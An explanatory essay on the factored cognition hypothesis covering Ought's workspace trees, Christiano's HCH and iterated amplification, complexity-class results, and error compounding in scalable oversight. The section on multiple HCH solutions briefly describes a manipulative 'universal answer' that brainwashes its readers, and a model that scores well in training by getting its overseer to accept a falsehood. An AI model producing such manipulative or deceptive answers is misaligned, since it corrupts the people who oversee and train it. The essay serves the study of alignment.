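# The factored cognition hypothesis: can a tree of people with little time each do any task we care about?

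## What the hypothesis says and why it was proposed

Factored cognition means solving a cognitive task, such as answering a question or analysing a dataset, by splitting it into small and mostly independent subtasks for workers who do not see the whole. The factored cognition hypothesis holds that enough people working this way, each with a few minutes and only a fragment of the problem, can together do thinking that would take one person months or years. The hypothesis is part of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based several training proposals on it from 2016 onwards. Ought, a non-profit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested it with human participants between 2018 and 2020.

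Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In fifteen minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but cannot learn enough physics to say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. The thought experiment then gives this person a hundred assistants, who are equally capable and motivated copies of them. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that the answer comes back at once. Every assistant gets a hundred assistants too, and so on. Three levels down, more than a million copies are at work, none for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks such an arrangement could do and which, if any, it could not.

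### The tree and its parts

The basic unit of Ought's 2018 design is the workspace. Each workspace gives one worker about fifteen minutes and shows them a question, a budget, and any answers to earlier subquestions. If the question is easy, the worker answers it and the workspace closes. Otherwise, they write a subquestion and give it part of the budget. A different worker receives the subquestion in a new workspace and has the same options. Each answer goes back to the workspace where the subquestion was written, so the workspaces form a tree with the original question at its root. The tree is finite because workers can only pass on budget they have received.

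Workers have no shared notebook or conversation, so they can pass on what they learn only by writing it into a question or an answer. In the strict form of the design, even the asker has no memory. The system treats a person as a function from what the workspace shows to a single action, so when an answer comes back, someone else may continue working on the question.

If workers could exchange only short plain-text messages, they couldn't include a whole novel with the question "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X?" or send back a long essay as the answer. Ought addressed this with pointers, which are short references to large objects. A worker can open a pointer fully or partly, or pass it on unopened. Pointers make some of the work resemble computer programming. A worker may receive pointers to a list and an instruction and, without reading either, arrange for other people to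 apply the instruction to every item.

Workers can also use the tree to decide how to approach a problem. A worker's first subquestion might be "What approach should we take to problem #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the problem. The worker receives the reply as another pointer, #2, and then asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. Ought considered this kind of meta-reasoning quite important, because without it the quality of the final answer depends on whatever way of dividing the problem the first worker thinks of in a few minutes.

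The success of ordinary teams supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to, because team members share context. A company that builds an electric car has separate people for the battery, the steering and the safety tests, and each may know little about the others' work. But they all know that they are building a car, and they pick up the rest in meetings, from drawings and over years in the trade. Ought (2018) had in mind "small, mostly context-free pieces", which people can supervise without knowing the big picture. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone could do a fully self-contained subtask without having seen the problem or even knowing that it concerns physics.

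### One multiplication, and a harder case

A simple arithmetic problem shows every step of the mechanism. Suppose the question is 23 × 45 and the budget allows seven workspaces. Each worker does their own additions but will multiply only numbers with a single non-zero digit.

```
What is 23 × 45?            budget 7    answer 1,035
├── What is 20 × 45?        budget 3    answer 900
│   ├── What is 20 × 40?    budget 1    answer 800
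│   └── What is 20 × 5?     budget 1    answer 100
└── What is 3 × 45?         budget 3    answer 135
    ├── What is 3 × 40?     budget 1    answer 120
    └── What is 3 × 5?      budget 1    answer 15
```

The first worker uses one unit of budget on their own workspace, splits 23 into 20 and 3, and gives three units to each part. The next two workers split 45 into 40 and 5. The worker who answers "15" doesn't know that the problem involves 23. Two workers then add the answers they receive, 800 + 100 and 120 + 15, and the first worker adds 900 to 135. The same procedure works for numbers with thousands of digits, but the workers would have to pass pointers to lists of digits and delegate the additions as well.

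The example is easy because the distributive law, (20 + 3) × 45 = 20 × 45 + 3 × 45, guarantees that correct pieces add up to a correct whole. Few questions that people care about have such a guarantee. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a more typical case, the choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. The worker at the root asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into the needs of particular groups of passengers, likely demand, capacity at bottlenecks, and waiting times. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later, which raises questions about interest rates and how much the city values the near future over the distant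 one.

These subquestions are all sensible, and most would help. But there is no formula for how many minutes of waiting time are worth a kilometre of torn-up street, so somebody in the tree has to make that value judgment from summaries alone. Christiano and his co-authors did not regard this as a defect. In their scheme, the way a person chooses subquestions and combines the answers defines a good answer, because no outside measure exists. But since the tree depends on that person's judgment, it can get the transit question wrong even if every worker at the bottom is right.

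### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's idealised version of the tree has no size limit. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Write H(Q; F) for the answer that a person H gives to question Q when they can put questions to F. Then the definition is one line:

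HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH)

A version that someone could in principle run starts from a person with no help and adds a level at a time:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q; nothing)

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; HCHₙ)

Ought's tree of workspaces is roughly a finite piece of this, with different people in place of the copies.

Christiano wanted to use HCH to specify what a person's judgment would be if they had far more time and help. An AI system that aims to follow the person's judgment needs such a specification, and HCH provides one without a theory of ethics or rationality. He thought HCH had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better. HCH is useful for the factored cognition hypothesis as a limiting case. If a person consulting endless copies of themselves could not do some task, there is no good reason to think a training method that only approximates HCH could do it.

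### Amplification and distillation

Nobody could hire enough workers for HCH, or even for a deep finite tree. If every worker asks two subquestions, a tree with n levels of help below the first person needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, so ten levels need 2,047 and thirty need more than two billion. Christiano's training proposal is meant to get the answers of such a tree without building it. It alternates two steps, amplification and distillation, which give Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, its title.

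Amplification makes a question-answerer stronger by letting it delegate. In an example of Christiano's, the current model can't answer directly whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but a person can work it out by asking the model other questions. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and the model answers that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

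Distillation then trains a new model to give that conclusion directly, using many such questions paired with the answers that the person and the old model reached together. In the next round the person works with the new model, which can answer the solubility question in one step, so the person can use their few subquestions on a harder question that depends on it. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme with a single operator, Amp(M), which is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

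With two subquestions per worker, each round needs one person and two calls to the model, no matter how many rounds came before. If each new model copied its teacher perfectly, which is a large assumption, the model after thirty rounds would give the same answers as the two-billion-worker tree. In small-scale runs, Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always somewhat less accurate than the combination it learned from, and that each extra level of depth reduced accuracy a little more, because a correct answer at that level depends on several correct answers below it.

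Cotra compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In it, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations uses the network to find better moves, and training teaches the network to predict the result of the search. The search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, while no comparable rules determine whether an answer about transit policy is good. The model's answers to such a question improve only through the way a person splits questions and combines the replies.

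Accounts differ on how the process starts. Cotra assumes a first model that can already do roughly what its human trainer does. Christiano and colleagues start from a model that answers at random. At first its replies are useless, so the human answers what they can unaided. The model learns those simple answers, which help the human answer slightly harder questions in the next round. To reduce human labour, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the answers.

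They tested this loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to find where an element ends up after up to 64 applications of a permutation σ. The decomposition rule halved the problem by replacing 2k applications of σ with k applications followed by another k. The models learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a short program decomposed the problems in place of the human, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments show that the training loop can work when a good decomposition already exists, but they don't test the factored cognition hypothesis itself.

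### Why use short-lived workers

The reasons for dividing thought so finely come from the difficulty of training an AI system on work that nobody can grade. If the aim were only to get a question answered, a single competent person with a free week would usually do better.

Machine learning needs a signal that tells a good output from a bad one, and no such signal is quickly available for the transit system. People cannot reliably judge a transit plan by looking at it, and learning from how transit systems turn out would take about ten years per data point. Cotra describes a trade-off between the remaining methods. Developers can reward an AI system for results that please its users, which lets it find strategies beyond human ability but also pushes it towards whatever stand-in for success the reward measures. Or they can train it to imitate people, which is safer but leaves it no better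 than the people it imitates. Factored cognition offers a way around this second limit. The AI system imitates people only on small steps, and the extra ability comes from the number of steps and how they fit together.

Short tasks are more practical for training a model to imitate people, because a laboratory can record many samples of what people do in ten minutes but hardly any of what one person does in ten years. Ought knew of only one concrete way to turn deliberation into training data, which was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

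The other attraction is that someone can inspect the work. The worker leaves after fifteen minutes, and whatever they knew about the task is in the workspace for anyone to read, so no one builds up a private understanding over months that an overseer cannot see. A bad result would have to come from a series of steps that each looked acceptable to some person. That can still happen, but it is better than having an answer with no record of how it was reached. Ought kept to this reasoning when it later turned to language models. Its 2022 tutorial, in a chapter again titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise with systems that learn only from final results, and treats decomposition as a precondition for the first kind.

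Distillation removes part of this benefit. The model learns from the tree's questions and answers, but it need not reason as the tree did. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it means an overseer can read the steps that produced the training data and not the steps the finished model takes to reach an answer. Whoever trains the model therefore needs another check on it, such as tools for examining its internals.

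How much a worker may see is a separate choice that greatly changes the hypothesis. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders, who later worked at Ought, distinguished two readings of Christiano's scheme. A high-bandwidth worker has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read as much of the material as fits into that time. A low-bandwidth worker may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The limit was meant to improve security, because a short input leaves less room for a message that could mislead or corrupt the worker.

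At that size, one could write down in advance what the person would do with every possible input and replace them with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. He also warned that it is tempting to picture the high-bandwidth version, because it seems plausible, and then mistakenly count Christiano's confidence in its favour, though that confidence was mostly about the low-bandwidth version.

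### Versions of the claim

People often mean different things by "factored cognition works", and a result that settles one of these claims may have no bearing on another.

The modest version is that some useful tasks can be factored. The multiplication example already shows that some tasks can, so the open question is how many tasks beyond arithmetic can be too. A long list of such tasks would be enough for someone who wants a research tool, and failure on one task would only remove that task from the list.

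A much stronger version of the hypothesis is that a tree can do any task, given unlimited workers. Cotra states a form of it as a condition for Christiano's scheme. The condition is that at least some people are above a certain threshold of general ability. Anyone above it can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given as much memory and time as they like and assistants of similar intelligence to delegate to. A tree of workers can in principle carry out any computation, so if it failed, it would have to be because the workers cannot find the right procedure in short, separate pieces. Experiments can hardly refute this version, because its defenders can always reply that a failed tree was too small.

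Christiano and colleagues state their key assumption in a form that sounds easier to accept, which is that a person coordinating several copies of a model must do better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be inefficient. If ten copies do ten per cent better than one, the result is still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another and have no careers or office politics to manage, so in these respects they should be easier to organise than a human team. But the gain has to recur in every round and exceed what distillation loses, so the assumption is much stronger over thirty rounds than over one. If at some level of ability ten copies do no better than one, training stalls there.

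Alignment researchers care most about cost. Christiano holds that a safe method has to be roughly as capable and as cheap as the unsafe methods it would replace, because otherwise competition will favour the unsafe ones. In this competitive version of the hypothesis, factoring can do any task at a cost comparable with that of other methods. This is weaker than the unlimited version in one respect, because factoring only has to match rival systems, not do everything an ideal intelligence could. Saunders stresses that the goal is limited to an agent about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, with no promise that the agent could directly solve every problem a human can. The competitive version is also stronger in one respect, because a tree that needs 10³⁰ workers to get the right answer satisfies the unlimited version but fails this one unless distillation can compress it.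 Cotra expects the finished model to cost about as much to run as any other, because it is just another trained model, but she leaves open what the training would cost.

In the last version, the tree judges answers that somebody else has produced instead of producing its own. The claim is that it can do this even for answers it could not have come up with.

### Producing answers and judging them

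Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) names the two activities factored generation and factored evaluation, and gives a small example of each. In factored generation, a participant might see the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to return a list. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and has to say which better answers that question.

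*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, gives an example of judging with more at stake, in which experts supply the answers at every level and the tree only chooses between them. Someone has to choose between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another advises it because over ten years it pays for itself in money and time. The person can't tell who is right, so they ask which factors should decide the matter. They get two lists, one with items such as appearance and effectiveness, the other with fraud and mutations. If they can't choose between these either, they ask what factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and what factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. They can check those answers by reading the posts and the trial. They then use the answers to pick the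 better list, compare surgery and glasses on the factors in it, and choose between the experts' original recommendations.

In March 2019, Ought switched its experiments from generating answers to evaluating them, partly for reasons of principle. Where experts or trained models can already give good answers, rebuilding those answers from tiny pieces wastes effort. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. The trees needed to generate answers for interesting tasks had also turned out to be extremely large. In training, a model can copy the answers a tree produces, but if it cannot copy them exactly, it also needs to know which of its imperfect attempts is better. A tree that compares answers provides this information directly, as a reward. Ought described factored evaluation as effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning (training by reward)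 instead of imitation in the distillation step. Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, also relies on people judging answers they did not produce.

Evaluating answers seems easier than producing them, and a tree may be able to judge answers it could not have produced. Christiano suspected that the gap is smaller than it looks, because people who can reliably evaluate arguments will find it much easier to build them together. Some gap remains, because a tree that can only compare answers needs someone else to supply a good one. If both answers are bad, it will choose the less bad one. A physicist could supply a good answer to the supersymmetry question after years of study, but the workers would still have to tell it from a plausible fake, with fifteen minutes each and no knowledge of physics.

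## What a tree of bounded workers can compute in principle

A tree of workers can run any computer program. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought argued in 2018 that this is possible because the workers can act as an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries it out. Interpreters work by recursion. To evaluate (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), an interpreter evaluates 3 + 4, evaluates 10 − 2 and multiplies the results. It would handle a longer expression inside either bracket the same way. A worker asked "What does this expression evaluate to?" can find the outermost operation, ask one subquestion about each part, and combine the answers by a rule from a short list. No worker has to know what the program is for or, with pointers, read more than a line or two of it.

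Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, tried this in Affable, a question-answering prototype that stores the actions people take in workspaces and reuses them later. He used the lambda calculus, a language in which everything is a function. The term λx.x is the identity function, which returns its input, and writing one term after another applies the first to the second. Ought reports that Elkins asked "What does [expression] evaluate to?" about just two terms. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies the identity function to itself and evaluates to λy.y. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so it evaluates to λw.w.

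He answered the subquestions by following the CEK machine, a standard procedure that evaluates such terms in small steps and tracks the current expression, the values of its variables and the work still to do. The machine has only a few rules, and evaluating these two terms uses all of them. From then on, Affable could evaluate every lambda term without a person, including exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions, and programs that loop forever. Elkins confirmed this by displaying the stored answers as program code and reading it.

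The demonstration also shows how little the workers must contribute for the tree to be universal. Elkins supplied only mechanical rules, so any insight into physics or transit policy in a later answer has to come from whoever writes the lambda term.

### Short tasks and polynomial depth

An interpreter may need any amount of time. Complexity theory gives a finer measure by sorting problems by how much time or memory they take as the input gets longer. In this analysis, each worker is a polynomial-time procedure, which takes at most some fixed power of the input length n in steps, such as n² or n³. The problems that one such worker can solve alone make up the class P.

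A tree of workers can solve a small logic puzzle by splitting it into cases. Let x and y each be true or false, and consider the statement that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of the two is true. Logicians call a statement of this form a quantified Boolean formula. The worker at the root tries both values of x, the next two workers each try both values of y, and the four at the bottom each check only one case.

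```
For every x, is there a y that works?     yes
├── x true: is there a y that works?      yes
│   ├── x true, y true                    no
│   └── x true, y false                   yes
└── x false: is there a y that works?     yes
    ├── x false, y true                   yes
    └── x false, y false                  no
```

A worker who handles "for every" answers yes only if both replies are yes, while a worker who handles "there is" needs only one yes. If the question were instead whether a single y works for every x, the workers at the bottom would check the same four cases, but in pairs that share a value of y. Each pair contains a "no", so the answer at the root would be no.

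With n variables, the tree is n levels deep and each worker still has a trivial task, but the bottom row has 2ⁿ workers. With 33 variables, that is 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive.

Formulas of this kind are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Any other problem in PSPACE can be translated quickly into such a formula, which is only polynomially longer than the original. A tree of polynomial depth can therefore solve everything in PSPACE. It can't solve anything more, because a single computer could go through the tree one branch at a time, remembering only the workspaces between the root and its current position.

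PSPACE is a large class. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of perfect play in any game with a polynomial number of moves and exact counts of exponentially large collections whose members are easy to check. PSPACE also includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays small. A tree can do this with the halving rule that Christiano and colleagues used for permutations. To find the state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a worker asks for the state after 2⁹⁹ steps, then asks for the state another 2⁹⁹ steps after that. The tree is only 100 levels deep, although the process has about 10³⁰ steps.

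Irving and colleagues proved their PSPACE result for debates before a judge. In the logic puzzle, one debater, Bob, chooses x to make the statement fail, the other, Alice, chooses y to make it hold, and the judge checks only the x and y they chose. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the statement is true. A judge with no debaters can decide problems in P, and one who checks a single proposed solution can decide problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn adds another "for every" or "there is" to the statements the judge can decide, and a polynomial number of turns covers all of PSPACE.

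A debate follows one path through a tree that workers would have to fill in completely. To count the primes below a large number, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. Bob points to the half he thinks is wrong, and they keep halving the range until the judge only has to test a single number. A debate can also be shallower than a tree. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, Alice names one and Bob wins by naming a better one, so two turns are enough to find the best of a thousand, while a tree of pairwise comparisons needs ten levels.

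These proofs treat the worker as an algorithm, but nobody can write down a real person's judgment as one. The results still hold. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes queries and returns answers, and notes that debate still covers PSPACE when the computation includes such a box. The older theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of any fact in PSPACE does not carry over in the same way. Trees resemble debate in this respect, because workers can use the answers they receive without knowing how anyone reached them.

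### Unlimited depth and pointers

HCH goes beyond PSPACE because its depth is unlimited. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares training proposals under three assumptions: the human is a polynomial-time procedure, training produces an optimal model, and the human can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy that makes the optimal model always answer correctly, even if the human can't check the answer.

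In the proofs, workers imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Hubinger at first put the whole tape into each question. A worker carried out one step of the machine and passed on the new tape in a subquestion. This works only while the tape fits into a workspace, so the proof gave PSPACE for HCH without pointers, which Christiano calls weak HCH.

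Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), no longer includes the tape in each question. Workers instead ask for the machine's state, and the symbol under its head, at step i. To answer, a worker asks the same about step i − 1, asks which symbols were on either side of the head at that step, and applies the machine's rule. Writing 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits, so short questions can cover an exponentially long run. HCH without pointers can therefore solve the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. However, the tree must be very deep, because the questions about step 10³⁰ go back through every earlier step. Each question also leads to several about the step before, so workers would repeat a vast amount of one another's work unless the system stored their answers.

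With pointers, workers can pass the tape by reference and look only at the part under the head. The tape can then be any length, and HCH can decide every problem in R, the class of problems that some program can decide in finite time.

| Arrangement | Class | Limit on the computation |
|---|---|---|
| One worker alone | P | polynomial time |
| Tree of polynomial depth, or debate | PSPACE | polynomial memory |
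| HCH without pointers | EXP | exponential time |
| HCH with pointers | R | must finish eventually |

Hubinger places AI safety via market making in the same two classes, EXP without pointers and R with them. In that proposal, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another offers arguments that would change the prediction. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate another system, also reaches EXP.

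Hubinger proved only lower bounds on what the proposals can compute. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a matching upper bound for language models that call copies of themselves in separate contexts. If each context has polynomial size, models with unlimited nesting can solve exactly the problems solvable in exponential time. The same limit applies to workers, because a small workspace has room for only exponentially many different questions, so one computer could work out a table of all the answers in exponential time. With nesting of constant depth, the models reach PSPACE, which a single model can also reach by periodically summarising its notes and continuing. They need less depth for PSPACE than a tree of short-lived workers does, because Yang and colleagues limit the size of a context but not the running time. Yang and colleagues also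 point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read, so if the answer is in one sentence of a long document, someone still has to find that sentence.

Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P, so HCH without pointers certainly beats a lone worker on some problems. Nobody has proved the same for PSPACE. Even the question of whether NP is larger than P was still open in December 2026, when complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Fortnow firmly believes that NP is larger. If he is right, PSPACE is larger than P too.

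### Running a program and finding one

All of these results assume a program that already solves the problem. In his proofs, Hubinger starts with a Turing machine that gives the right answer and builds the workers' instructions from its table of rules. Nobody has such a machine for choosing between two transit plans, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that workers may not be able to find the right program through short tasks.

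A tree could in theory search for a program that does the task. Workers could go through all possible programs in order of length, running each for a while and checking its output. But the number of programs doubles with every added bit, and someone has to recognise the right one. It is easy to recognise a program that solves Sudoku, but hard to recognise one that ranks transit plans well. The complexity results are not evidence for or against Christiano's claim that people are above some threshold of generality, because that claim is about whether people can find the programs they need.

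Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they are also a poor guide to what a particular person can do in a fixed fifteen minutes. A commenter on Hubinger's post remarked that they could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) is among the hardest problems in NP and multiplication is in P.

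*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the classes measure the wrong kind of ability. Even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of PSPACE-hard problems. Its advantage over people probably comes from having learned facts about the world that they haven't. The objection fits the transit example well, because much of the difficulty there is in knowing how passengers will behave. Deeper recursion can't supply this knowledge unless some worker can look it up or work it out from data.

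Another commenter used the theorems against the safety case for such proposals. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models that the theorems describe, so arguments that a proposal is safe because its optimal model is safe would not apply to any model people train. One reply was that the optimum still matters, just as researchers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. That is a reason to prefer a proposal with a good optimum, but it leaves open how a model behaves when it falls short of it. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy, did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE, and concluded only that human supervision need not, in principle, be what limits a system.

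### When HCH has more than one solution

The definition HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH) is an equation that can have several solutions or none. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, the equation reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any set of answers satisfies. If he instead contradicts the reply, no fixed yes-or-no answer satisfies the equation.

A reader of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) raised a more worrying case in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person who reads it into giving the same answer to whoever asked them. Every copy of Hugh would then answer as Hugh would after consulting the machine, so the definition would hold. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a class of solutions unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone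 has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one by itself.

In theory, Ought's budgets prevent an answer from existing merely because every copy is repeating it. A worker with one unit of budget has to answer alone, so their answer doesn't depend on the tree. That answer determines what a worker with two units will hear and therefore what they will answer, and so on up to the root. A manipulative answer can still spread upwards, but some worker has to write it first. Another reader suggested that Hugh could pass along the whole chain of questions so far, which would let a copy notice that it is going in a circle.

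The objection has more force for training. In imitative amplification, the training signal measures how closely the model agrees with the person who consults it. If the person accepts a falsehood from the model and repeats it, the model scores as well as it would for a truth. Building up from simple questions makes this less likely, because the person can answer those unaided, but it can still happen once the questions are too hard for a person to check.

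### Errors that add up

The theorems also assume that workers never make mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the final answer is right only if every step is, and each worker independently gets their step right 99% of the time. The chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For N steps with error rate ε, the chance is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes is at most e^(−εN). If each worker asks two others for help, down through ten levels, the tree has 2,047 workers, and at the same reliability they would all be right about once in a billion attempts.

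Some trees tolerate mistakes better than others. In the logic puzzle, a worker who needs only one "yes" still answers correctly if one reply is correctly "yes" and the other is "yes" by mistake. In a long sum, a single mistake makes the total wrong.

The standard remedy in computing is to repeat each step and take a vote. If three workers do each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance that all 200 steps succeed rises to 94%.

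| Workers per step | Chance that a step fails | All 200 steps right | All 2,047 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 13% | about one in a billion |
| 3 | 0.03% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.8% | 98% |

Voting adds little work, because each extra pair of voters cuts the error rate by a large factor. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on this relationship for language models.

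But the arithmetic depends on the workers making different mistakes. Suppose that all workers get one step in a thousand wrong, and that other, independent errors bring the total error rate back to 1%. One worker per step still gets through 200 steps 13% of the time. Three per step succeed about 78% of the time instead of 94%, and no number of workers can raise that above 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. If all the errors were shared, voting would leave the success rate at 13%.

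Voting makes answers worse on some questions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if workers are more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, the chance that a majority vote is right falls to zero as the number of voters grows. Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula in which N workers whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent workers. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred workers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the workers share.

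HCH is an extreme case of correlated errors, since all its workers are copies of one person, Hugh. If the copies see identical workspaces and respond in the same way, a thousand of them are no better than one. Rewording the question for each copy might make their errors somewhat less correlated. Using different people, as Ought did, would too, though people who learned from the same textbooks also share misconceptions.

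Majority voting fails on open-ended questions, because two workers who each write a good paragraph about a transit plan will hardly ever write the same one. Christiano addressed this in 2016 with reliability amplification, which uses several copies of an agent that usually works to get one that works more often. Amplification needs this because it compounds failures. If ten copies with a 1% failure rate all have to succeed, the group fails almost 10% of the time. If a new model learns from the group and inherits its failure rate, a group of ten copies of that model fails 63% of the time, and another round leaves almost no chance of success.

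In his proposal, three agents discuss the problem and each suggests an action. They then vote for every suggestion they approve of, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. If each agent goes wrong with a small probability ε, two or more go wrong with a probability of only about 3ε², so the failure rate depends almost entirely on the cases with one bad agent, which have a probability of about 3ε. Choosing at random in those cases would select the bad suggestion a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about ε, the same as for a single agent. The scheme helps only if the two good agents can recognise good suggestions better than chance.

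Christiano gave an example in which no procedure for combining agents can get the failure rate below 1%. Of a hundred possible answers, 99 are good and one is bad. The agents choose among them at random, and those with good answers have no way to agree with one another. When three agents are combined, they also need to be about equally able, because a much cleverer one that has gone wrong could persuade the others or choose failures too subtle for them to see. Arguing over suggestions also leaves the agents less time for the problem.

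Tasks with many steps are harder still. Three good agents may start with three different plans, and whichever first action wins the vote commits the group to a plan that only one of them understands. If that agent later fails, the others can't carry on. Christiano answered that the agents would have to write shared notes good enough for any of them to continue from. This is hard for workers who have fifteen minutes and see only a fragment of the task.

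Suppose a round of delegation adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two makes progress if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R, meaning that delegation adds more capability than is lost in restoring reliability. Training by reward needs less reliability amplification, because an evaluator who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 1%, and the model still has good reason to avoid very bad actions. For training by imitation, Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain, and he expected that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if it did not hold.

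## Whether workers can use ideas they have no time to learn

A tree can run any program, but somebody has to find the program. For most hard problems, finding it takes ideas that people need months or years to learn, and a worker with fifteen minutes, or even a day, can't learn them. Paul Christiano thinks a large enough tree could still solve these problems, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts it.

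### Why short-lived workers might be enough

In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which prints Yudkowsky's objections with Christiano's replies, Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. This didn't worry him, because he thinks even people with only a short time "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face".

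One premise of the conclusion is the threshold of generality in Cotra's summary, above which a person can solve any problem given enough time, memory and help. Another is that many short-lived people can replace one long-lived person. A long-lived person can study calculus one year and use it the next, but in a tree, whoever studies calculus leaves before they can use it. Later workers must either do without anything that person learned but couldn't write down, or recover it another way.

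Christiano defended this last premise in *Universality and security amplification*. Suppose a translator has picked up French from thousands of examples. They can translate a sentence but can't state the rules they follow, so they don't know how to split the job. Christiano proposed splitting such jobs anyway and accepting a worse translation, since nobody looks at the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the tree may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He called the worker an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. The proposal depends on whether enough copies of this person could still form arbitrarily smart groups, in which case he calls the overseer universal. A universal tree could learn to use outside information, including the knowledge of people who speak French, and keep what it learned.

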